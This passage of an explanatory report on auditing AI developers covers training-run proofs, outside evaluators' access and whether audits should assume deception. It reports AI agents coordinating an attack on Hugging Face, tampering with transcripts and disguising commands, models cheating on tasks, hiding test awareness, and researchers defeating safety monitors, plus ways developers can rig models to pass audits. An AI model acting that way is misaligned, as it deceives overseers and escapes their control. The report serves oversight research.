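All of these methods reveal data or weights to a verifier. A zero-knowledge proof of training keeps both secret while showing that every update followed the agreed procedure on the data the developer committed to.

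Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. *zkDL* (2023) proved each update of a network with 10 million parameters in less than a second. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review by the team behind *ReplayAudit*, the system VeriLoRA worked on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It took two to four minutes to prove each step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so proving 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days. VeriLoRA covers only a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computation, in which the original weights are frozen and a small addition to them is trained.

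If the developer will share the data, repeating the training is a much faster check than a zero-knowledge proof. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), training a simple model for one pass and checking it by repetition took 7 seconds, while training it with a zero-knowledge proof took 72.

A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. The full title of Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of training, but the system proves how well committed weights perform on inputs that the auditor chooses. That could show a gap between two groups' scores, but not how the developer trained the model. The choice of random numbers also matters. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a public seed can determine which examples the model sees, but the system also has a private mode that keeps the seed hidden.

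*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Because they do hide the data, an auditor may have proof that the model was trained on a dataset that nobody outside the company has read.

| Method | Cost | Largest model | Main weakness in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-based seed and memory tests | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated steps | 1 billion parameters | Misses small additions of data |
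| Random checks of a sealed fine-tuning record | Depends on the number of steps repeated | 7 billion | Likely to miss a few false steps |
| Exactly repeatable pretraining | About 5 times ordinary training | 1.61 billion | Someone has to repeat the steps |
| Checking program on the developer's machines | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2.02 billion | The developer might tamper with the program |
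| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | About 1,000 times the step | 13 billion | Keeps the data hidden from the auditor |

Developers can now prove individual outputs from Llama 4 Maverick, a model about 250 times as large as the one Donaghy and colleagues made fully repeatable.

### Sending outsiders to examine a training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside experts examine how a leading developer trained a model after pretraining. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues harmful goals of its own. Apollo argues that a model may reason openly about deceiving its trainers early in training and later stop writing such reasoning down, so tests of the finished model find nothing. In a longer version of the proposal, Apollo judges it more likely than not that scheming, if it arises, will be detectable during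 training and much harder to detect afterwards. Apollo admits that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice, and it plans to offer these assessments itself.

The lightest kind of assessment is a checkpoint evaluation, in which the evaluator tests saved versions of the model without seeing training data. Competitors could learn from the model's written-out thoughts if they obtained large numbers of them, but Apollo thinks developers can limit this risk by keeping the work on their own machines and restricting how much data leaves them. The developer could also run the evaluator's tests itself and send the results. That exposes less, but the evaluator must then trust the developer's choice of checkpoints and its report. Publishing fingerprints of the checkpoints during training would at least prevent the developer from inventing them later.

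In a data inspection, the evaluator reads the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning tasks, the model's attempts at those tasks, and the programs that assign rewards. Secrets are harder to protect here because an evaluator could pass on a valuable training method in a few sentences. Apollo mainly proposes a confidentiality agreement, but also suggests starting with an old training run or sharing only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Evaluators could instead submit questions about the data for an AI model to answer, and receive only the scores. A dishonest developer could falsify those scores, so this AI model would have to run on sealed hardware that signs the results.

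Apollo expects data inspections to help against dishonest developers as well. If a company trained a model to serve one client secretly, or to underperform on tests, the instructions would probably appear somewhere in the training data. But inspectors can find them only if the company hands over all of the data. Both the technical methods and the outside assessments are therefore necessary, because the methods can show that the declared data produced the model and the assessors can judge whether those data are acceptable.

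A process review covers the developer's decisions during training. The developer logs each problem it noticed and how it responded, such as by going back to an earlier checkpoint or adding new examples. Apollo considers this log much easier to share than the data, since the developer could black out sensitive details.

The review matters because honest repairs can hide a problem just as deliberate tuning would. Suppose the loan company, with no intent to deceive, checks each version of its model with SHAP and retrains whenever postcode gets a large share. If each attempt has a 30% chance of removing the bias, a 20% chance of only hiding it from SHAP and a 50% chance of changing nothing, 40% of the models that eventually pass the check will still be biased. The company has selected the model for its SHAP report, much as Heo and colleagues' retraining selected for a particular saliency map.

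An auditor who reads the log can rely on tools that the developer didn't use to guide its repairs. Without the log, the auditor might choose SHAP and treat a clean result as independent evidence, even if the developer had used SHAP to guide the repairs. Apollo worries most about developers who find disturbing reasoning in a language model and repeatedly add nicer-looking reasoning to the training data. It concedes that nobody yet knows how many such repairs are too many.

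### What a true record can miss

Proof that training followed the declared procedure doesn't show that the procedure is safe. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit of their model wouldn't remove its biases. Xia and colleagues' *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes from its scope harmful data that the developer declares, because training on such data is consistent with the training record.

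Reading a model's training data is of limited help in predicting how the model will behave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how training GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Other researchers have since produced similar effects with harmless or unrelated data. The amount of bad data is also a poor predictor of how misaligned a model will become. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% of a harmful dataset led to a misalignment rate of 20%, while training on a different 5% led to a rate of up to 60%.

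A dishonest developer could also write training data to pass an inspection. A screen for harmful examples may miss harmless-looking ones that still misalign a model, and a developer who knows how the screen works could rewrite the data until it passes. Auditors should therefore keep their screening methods private until the developer has committed to a fixed dataset.

Finally, a developer may leave an entire run out of the record. The simplest way is to declare the finished weights as the starting point. Deriving the starting weights from an agreed seed prevents this for models trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned model starts from an existing one, so the record must also cover that model's training. A developer could also train a biased model in secret and use its answers as examples for the official run. Accounting for all of a company's computing power might reveal a large hidden run,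 but is unlikely to reveal one that took five minutes on one graphics processor.

### The loan model with a complete record

Suppose the loan company hands over everything on the list above, and the auditor can repeat the training exactly. The table shows what this record would add for each way of misleading the auditor.

| What the company did | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Retrained the model to make its explanations play down the postcode | An extra goal in the training code |
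| Added a detector that switches to a harmless rule for artificial records | The detector in the code, and artificial records in its training data |
| Edited the weights after training | A mismatch with the weights that the auditor reproduces |
| Rigged the starting weights | A mismatch with the agreed seed |
| Trained many versions and submitted one that passed | The discarded versions, unless the company trained them in secret |
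| Used a secretly biased model to label the applications | The labels, but perhaps not where they came from |
| Learned honestly from biased loan decisions | An honest training run on those decisions |

The record is most useful against direct tampering with the model. A loan model is also easier to check, because it may be small enough for the auditor to repeat the whole training run instead of a sample of it. If the company refused to show its customers' data, a zero-knowledge proof might be a practical alternative. At zkDL's speed of under a second per update, proving 10,000 updates of a network with 10 million parameters would take less than three hours.

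The last two rows of the table are harder because the problem is what the labels mean. An auditor who reads thousands of rejected applications can't tell from the files alone which refusals were unfair, or whether a loan officer or a hidden model made them.

A repeatable training run also lets the auditor experiment. The auditor could retrain the model without one branch's decisions. If the difference between Black and white applicants' scores then shrinks sharply, those decisions are a likely cause, and the auditor knows which records to investigate. The auditor could also train the model on whether customers repaid their loans instead of whether an officer approved them, though repayment data don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

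## What access outside auditors receive in 2026

Outside evaluators of the leading AI models typically query the model, read its written reasoning and rely on the company's account of how it trained the model. They do not receive what they would need to repeat the training run.

### Queries and written reasoning

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release (METR, 2026). METR could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, both on OpenAI's servers. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before answering, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received doesn't include weights, activations or training data. With the same access, an auditor of the loan model could submit matched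 applications but couldn't run a probe for race, which requires activations.

METR tried to estimate the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, so METR considered neither figure reliable. METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

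METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models seemed better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether they had, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. An evaluator who can read only the model's reasoning can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol detected fewer tests or just wrote about them less.

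Governments also test models before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested pre-release snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research. After publishing its first cybersecurity results for Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer snapshot, which did better and was the first to complete both of its simulated networks. Results for one snapshot may therefore not hold for a later one.

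### Visits, interviews and internal documents

METR had broader access for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used AI agents in their own work. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

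METR argued in part that the models' written reasoning was useful for monitoring them. Its evidence included the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, information about the models' design, and METR's own experiments. Statements about training are much weaker evidence than records that an outsider can check.

Some evaluators have worked inside the companies. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that checks its AI agents for serious misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, done with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These outsiders ran their own tests on internal systems, but they tested the monitoring around the models, not the models' internal computation.

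The most detailed published account of auditors' access is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning.

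OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. Some of the evidence was still false because the agents had tampered with it. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it ran, though always on a small scale.

METR thinks independent investigators need more than transcripts and interviews. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper investigation, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

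Outsiders also review evidence that the developer produced. For a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Reviewers can reject a developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. But a reviewer who sees only results can't tell whether someone altered the model to produce them.

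| What the evaluator received | Example | What the evaluator still had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and raw reasoning | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | That the reasoning shows what drives the model's behaviour |
| Pre-release snapshots | UK AISI on Mythos Preview | That the released version behaves the same way |
| Transcripts from the company's systems | METR on the Hugging Face attack | That the company supplied all the important ones |
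| Statements about training | METR's Frontier Risk Report | That the statements are true |
| An unredacted risk report | METR on Opus 4.6 | That the company's measurements are sound |

### Whose interpretability tools?

Outsiders regularly run their own interpretability tools on models with public weights, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Llama 3.3 70B. METR doesn't mention any such work when it describes its access to the leading closed models. Evaluators may have done some under confidentiality agreements, but the interpretability results that outsiders cite about these models come mainly from the developers.

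Even with access, auditors are limited by the interpretability tools available. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, found that simple methods such as linear probes are starting to enter everyday use. Auditors use more advanced methods experimentally, but these are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

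Test results from Mythos Preview illustrate why outsiders want to run the tools themselves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), reports that in 0.8% of cases the model said it was being tested. In another 6.5%, its internal activations showed awareness of a test that it didn't mention. If those figures are right, an evaluator who only read the reasoning would have caught about one in nine of the cases where the model was aware of a test.

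Both figures come from Anthropic's own analysis, which used probes and a tool that describes activations in words. Such tools can produce false descriptions. An outsider without the activations can't check whether the 6.5% includes false alarms or misses other cases.

### The case for equal access

Apollo Research and AVERI argue that evaluators should assume a model always knows when it is being tested, and that this affects the results of any black-box test. They ask companies to give outside evaluators at least the following:

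- the raw chain of thought;
- the ability to fine-tune the model;
- versions with fewer safeguards;
- the model's activations, and all relevant tools.

Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to study how the model o3's reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. When the researchers removed such reasoning from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary query access doesn't allow. The results support the claim that a model can behave better when it thinks about being tested, but they cover only one, fairly old model.

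They also ask that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. For example, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misbehaviour increased. Under the proposal, an outsider could repeat the test on a version of the model with the same adjustment.

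If outside auditors get the same access as the company's own evaluators, nobody has to decide in advance what every audit needs. The company's own use of this access already shows that it is feasible. But if the company also supplies the adjustment meant to suppress the model's awareness of testing, outside auditors have to trust that it does this and nothing else. Auditors with access to the model's activations could look for the direction that represents this awareness themselves.

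Apollo Research and AVERI also argue that signals in a model's activations are harder for safety training to suppress than signals in its answers. This may be true of ordinary safety training, but the argument is weaker when the developer is adversarial, because a developer can train a model specifically to defeat a monitor that reads its activations. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it performs such evaluations.

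### Who controls the access and the findings

A company can deny access to an evaluator it has worked with before. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar US organisations received it. This was the first time Anthropic had done so, and it didn't explain why when ITPro asked. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. A UK government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

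Companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

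OpenAI could redact private information from the public report on the Hugging Face investigation, and it limited the report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. METR's private report contained more than a hundred. As a safeguard, OpenAI and METR agreed that the public report would open with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In the Hugging Face investigation, that free use was worth roughly $400,000. METR also says its staff knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right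 of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific provisions on access. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

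The Code doesn't define what access is appropriate for outside evaluators, though it lists activations and gradients among the things a company's in-house evaluators may need. Apollo Research and AVERI want governments to clarify what outsiders should get, and giving them the same access as in-house evaluators would be one way to do so. The Code also lets a company go without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, or if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

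California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. These disclosures make it easier to see when a company has used no outsiders, but the law doesn't give any outsider a right to access the weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. It also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports and doesn't guarantee white-box access.

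### Giving deep access without leaks

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Someone who copies the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's safeguards or sell it to a competitor. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, in a project that Google supported. Besides theft, the risks they list include accidental exposure, tampering with the model, and login details that still work after an evaluation ends.

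Attackers can also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

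The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, points out that a company's own teams know its systems best, and says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. This is a fair reason to keep internal testing, but it doesn't justify withholding access from outsiders, who need more help from the company because they know its systems less well.

The simplest arrangement is to bring the auditor to the model. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms where auditors could examine the weights but not take a copy away. METR's visits to OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can host outsiders for days or weeks, although no comparable account describes a visit to examine weights. The company can inspect whatever leaves the building, and it may also be able to watch auditors work, which would reveal their methods before the next audit.

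*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and finds that current arrangements rarely provide it. A sealed processor could protect both sides. In a prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, it hid the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would extend this approach to a model's internals. The model would run on sealed hardware, and evaluators would study it through a standard interface that provides analytical signals but not the raw weights. A separate system would control what information leaves, to limit how much anyone could reconstruct from it. The sealed hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

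The details of that interface would determine which audits are possible. If it returned only activations for a fixed set of layers, evaluators could train probes on them but couldn't change an activation to see whether the model uses it. To build a natural language autoencoder, evaluators would also need permission and enough computing power to train copies of the model inside the sealed system. If the interface supported only a short list of approved tools, a developer could prepare the model for all of them.

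## Whether an audit should assume that the developer is adversarial

A developer that knows which tools an auditor may use can manipulate its model so that those tools give misleading results, but most developers may never try. How much effort an auditor should spend guarding against this depends on what else could have gone wrong with the evidence and on who has to believe the report.

### Four kinds of developer

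A careful developer gives the auditor the right model and accurate records. The auditor can trust this evidence and only has to account for errors in the interpretability tools.

A careless developer makes mistakes that it doesn't intend and may not benefit from. It might send an old version of the weights or lose the record of how it cleaned the data. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists similar problems in research on online platforms. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and errors in data that platforms shared have undermined published research. Neither problem proves that anyone meant to mislead the researchers.

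A developer under pressure hides problems through its ordinary work, without anyone intending it. This can happen when it repairs a model until a tool stops flagging problems, or when it chooses between models. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, point out that even a coding agent told simply to optimise a metric could select a model whose output happens to suit the company. Managers can add to the pressure. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey of Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the US regulator, in which 39% reported undue pressure from management. Careless mistakes can make a model look better or worse, but this pressure nearly always makes it look better.

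A deceptive developer alters the model or the evidence to mislead the auditor. Chou and colleagues assume a company that wants a convenient result but fears the penalty for an outright lie. It would pick a favourable model from hundreds and describe this vaguely as "model search", but it wouldn't forge a training log the way a bolder company might.

| Evidence | Careless developer | Pressured developer | Deceptive developer |
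|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the developer | May describe the wrong version | Likely to look too clean | A clean one is worth almost nothing |
| A standard tool that the auditor runs on the weights | Sound if the weights are the right ones | Weak if the developer used the same tool to guide repairs | Weak, because the developer could prepare for it |
| A tool that the auditor chooses after receiving the weights | Sound if the weights are the right ones | Mostly sound | Useful if it doesn't share a weakness with the expected tools |
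| Decisions on the auditor's own private test cases | Sound for the version tested | Sound | Sound for common behaviour if the model can't recognise the test |
| A fingerprint that matches the model in use | Catches accidental mix-ups | Doesn't address the problem | Catches a swapped model but not a manipulated one |
| A training record that the auditor can reproduce | Exposes gaps and mistakes | Shows the repairs if it covers discarded versions | Exposes tampering unless the developer hid a whole run |

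A careless or pressured developer will usually answer an auditor's questions truthfully. If the auditor asks which tools guided the repairs, such a developer will name them, and the auditor can avoid those tools. A deceptive developer can lie, so the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's answers.

### The case for assuming deception

The case for treating every developer as potentially deceptive rests on four claims: developers have a motive to deceive, manipulation takes little effort, auditors are unlikely to discover it afterwards, and the audit report has to convince people who don't trust the developer.

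In the loan example, the company has a motive to cheat because it would lose its customers after a bad report. Companies also control much of the checking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. But cheating is risky. Suppose a company would lose $10 million by failing an audit and $50 million if someone caught it cheating. Cheating then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%, so the motive depends partly on how good auditors are at detecting it.

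Manipulation can take very little effort. Bareeva and colleagues disguised a weapon detector's rifle feature with about five minutes of fine-tuning. Chou and colleagues show that a developer can also reverse the decision on one chosen person without changing anyone else's score. They used models made of many decision trees. Each person lands in one "leaf" of each tree, and the score depends on the sum of the values in those leaves. Suppose applicants A and B share a leaf in the first tree but land in different leaves in the second. The developer raises the shared leaf by 1 and lowers A's leaf in the second tree by 1. The two changes cancel for A, so only B's total rises.

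In general, the developer has to solve one linear equation per person. The vector φᵢ lists the leaves in which person i lands. The developer needs a change Δθ in the leaf values that makes Δθ·φᵢ equal to the desired shift for the target and zero for everyone else. Chou and colleagues prove that a solution exists for every target exactly when the distinct vectors φᵢ are linearly independent, which in practice requires a model with enough leaves. The same theorem covers neural networks with a large enough last hidden layer.

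In tests on four datasets, two of them about credit, the method could reverse any one person's decision in the validation data, with a single exception, while keeping everyone else's score fixed and the model's error within 1% of the original. A developer could use it on an applicant who has complained, or on a case that a regulator plans to examine, and an auditor who could only query the model would see nothing wrong.

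There is much less evidence that manipulation is this cheap against the newer tools that researchers use on language models.

Auditors may also struggle to discover the deception later. Godinot and colleagues consider a company that leaves its model unchanged but falsifies some of the answers it gives the auditor. If the true gap between two groups' approval rates is d, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group in the test has n people, the company must falsify at least (d − ε) × n answers, rounded up. With 200 people in each group, hiding a gap one percentage point above the tolerated level takes only two false answers.

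The auditor can include some people whose correct answers it already knows. If m of N answers are false and the company can't recognise the k known cases, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

Small deceptions are the hardest to catch. With 20 known cases among 400, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of catching a developer who gave two false answers. Hiding a gap ten times as large would take 20 false answers, which would raise the chance to 64%.

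A developer can select from many models without leaving any false evidence. Chou and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models for each dataset, varying the type of model, its settings and the treatment of the data. They kept those whose error was within 1% of that of a model chosen in good faith. On the German credit data, this left 26 models. For 48.5% of the 200 applicants tested, at least one of these models reversed the decision. When the models also had to pass four checks, including one for discrimination, the share fell to 35%. On a larger set of home-equity applications, it fell from 12.8% to 9.3%.

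An auditor with the code and data for the chosen model could retrain it and get exactly the same result without learning how the developer had chosen it. Chou and colleagues conclude that the selection would be exposed only by pre-registration, in which the developer commits in advance to which models it will try and how it will choose between them. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards from ten fields, including credit scoring, and found no field that requires pre-registration. Some researchers do it voluntarily.

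Their experiment selected models for their decisions, but a company could search the same candidates for convenient SHAP values instead.

Whether an audit should assume an adversarial developer also depends on its audience. Someone who already trusts the loan company may want an audit only to catch honest mistakes. A regulator who suspects the company of concealing discrimination needs more, because an audit that assumes the company is honest can't establish whether it is. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between audits that reduce uncertainty for a private decision and audits that make a commitment credible to people with little reason to trust it.

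These claims justify taking deception seriously when the stakes are high, but they don't establish that it is common.

### The case against

Researchers made all the manipulated models in the experiments on saliency maps and feature visualizations. Those experiments show what a company could do, but they don't identify one that has done it in a real audit. Geirhos and colleagues themselves thought such manipulation might rarely be plausible. It may seem excessive to design every audit around something nobody appears to have caught a company doing.

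However, there have been few opportunities to catch a developer manipulating interpretability tools. Outsiders rarely get to run them on closed models, and successful manipulation would stay hidden. Suppose auditors had completed twenty such audits, each with a 50% chance of exposing any manipulation, and had found none. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of audits manipulated would still be about 28%.

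Companies have also tailored other kinds of evidence to a regulator's methods. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents from Meta, which feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could cut its revenue by up to 4.8%. Japanese regulators were judging its efforts against scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the requirement.

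Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The search results were accurate, but they became a poor guide to scams that used other words. The episode is evidence that a large company will study a regulator's test and prepare for it. It is much weaker evidence that a company would falsify a neural network's internals.

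Cost is a stronger objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a leading AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one meant to catch deception could cost several million dollars a year. If regulators required the expensive kind of every developer, they would get fewer audits, and small developers might not be able to afford any.

But an auditor can get some protection against deception at almost no extra cost by choosing its tools after receiving the weights, keeping its test cases private and recording a fingerprint of the model. Godinot and colleagues propose another inexpensive measure. The company answers many more questions than the auditor needs, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method to retrieve only the answers it wants without revealing which ones they are. A company that wants to conceal a gap then has to falsify many more answers, which makes it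 easier to catch. Most of the extra cost of an adversarial audit comes from verifying the training record and monitoring the company continuously.

Suspicion may also make the developer less cooperative. Auditors need the developer's engineers to explain unfamiliar code and set up secure access. Most outside evaluators also work by invitation, and companies that expect to be treated with suspicion may invite someone else. But companies routinely pay penetration testers to attack their computer systems as a criminal would. Brundage and colleagues cite this as evidence that an adversarial method is compatible with a friendly relationship. The comparison is imperfect, because a penetration tester plays an outside attacker and doesn't ask whether the client is lying. Applying the same checks to every developer would help, since no company could then take them as an accusation. The checks also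 benefit honest companies by making their clean reports more convincing.

Perhaps the best objection to assuming an adversarial developer is that carelessness and ordinary pressure may cause far more failures than deceit. An auditor who spends the budget on checking hardware signatures has less time to notice mislabelled training data. Suppose an ordinary audit catches 70% of the faults that nobody deliberately hid and 10% of the deliberately hidden ones. For the same money, an audit designed around deception catches 60% and 50% respectively. The ordinary audit then finds more faults overall if fewer than one in five is deliberately hidden. If a deliberately hidden fault does twice as much harm as any other, the adversarial audit becomes the better choice once more than about one fault in nine is deliberately hidden.

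Nobody knows the real figures, but the trade-off is milder than these invented ones suggest, because many checks catch both accidents and deliberate manipulation. A fingerprint check detects a swapped model whether an engineer uploaded the wrong file or an executive ordered the switch.

### How other fields handle dishonesty

Emissions testing relied too heavily on a predictable test. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official test and reduced pollution only during it. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with measuring equipment on board. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety evaluations deception-proof.

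One lesson of the Volkswagen emissions scandal is that auditors should measure a model in normal use, where it has no test to recognise. This is harder with AI, because the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars could drive an ordinary customer's car, while many AI models run only on the developer's servers. Anyone with the right equipment can measure exhaust, but no instrument gives an independent reading of whether a network contains a feature for race. The cars also polluted on ordinary journeys, so a few long drives were enough to expose them, whereas a model may misbehave only on very rare inputs. Someone had to write the software that recognised Volkswagen's emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to, so different behaviour under test is weaker evidence of dishonesty in an AI developer than it was in a carmaker.

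US standards long told financial auditors to assume neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many other countries use, has strengthened its rules on fraud for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to its *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). Auditors must keep a questioning mindset, consider evidence that contradicts the accounts and challenge managers' assumptions, according to the IAASB's guidance on scepticism (2025). They must also assess risks through what the IAASB (2025) calls a "fraud lens". Ciferi's *ISA 240 revised vs current comparison* reports that the revision deletes two principles about scepticism, and its list of the old rules includes one that let auditors accept records as genuine.

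The international standard also identifies where fraud is most likely. Auditors presume that a company may have misstated its revenue, and they treat managers overriding internal controls as a risk in every audit. Interpretability auditors could similarly presume manipulation wherever the developer supplied the explanation or knew about the tool in advance, and be less suspicious of evidence that would be hard to fake.

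Financial auditors have an advantage, however, because they can check a company's records against records held by others. If a company claims to have $5 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. Usually nobody outside an AI company can confirm what a feature does or which examples went into training. Financial auditors also have settled rules about what accounts should contain, while researchers still disagree about what counts as a correct explanation of a model.

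Even with these advantages, financial auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, according to Brundage and colleagues, who cite the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for the audit, so it had a strong reason to keep the client happy. Many people believe that a completed audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Readers could easily make the same mistake about a clean interpretability report.

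Arms-control inspectors assume that the other side might cheat. The New START treaty, for example, let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Neither country had to trust the other's declarations, because inspectors could visit a base and count what was there. Like AI auditors, they also faced the problem that the details that would prove compliance are often the ones the inspected party most wants to keep secret.

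Missiles are large, and building more takes factories and time. A person can carry a copy of a model's weights out of a building on a small drive, and a short training run can change what the model does. Counting objects at declared sites would therefore reveal much less about AI. Treaty inspections also depend on continued consent. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and no court could force it to readmit inspectors. A national regulator has more power over a domestic lender, which it can fine or close.

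### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels instead of making one assumption about the developer for every audit. An audit at a higher level relies less on the company's honesty. The levels describe audits of a whole AI company, including its security and decision-making, and interpretability is only one of the methods these audits use.

| Level | Duration | Access to the model and its training | What it can do about deception | Estimated cost | Feasibility in January 2026 |
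|---|---|---|---|---|---|
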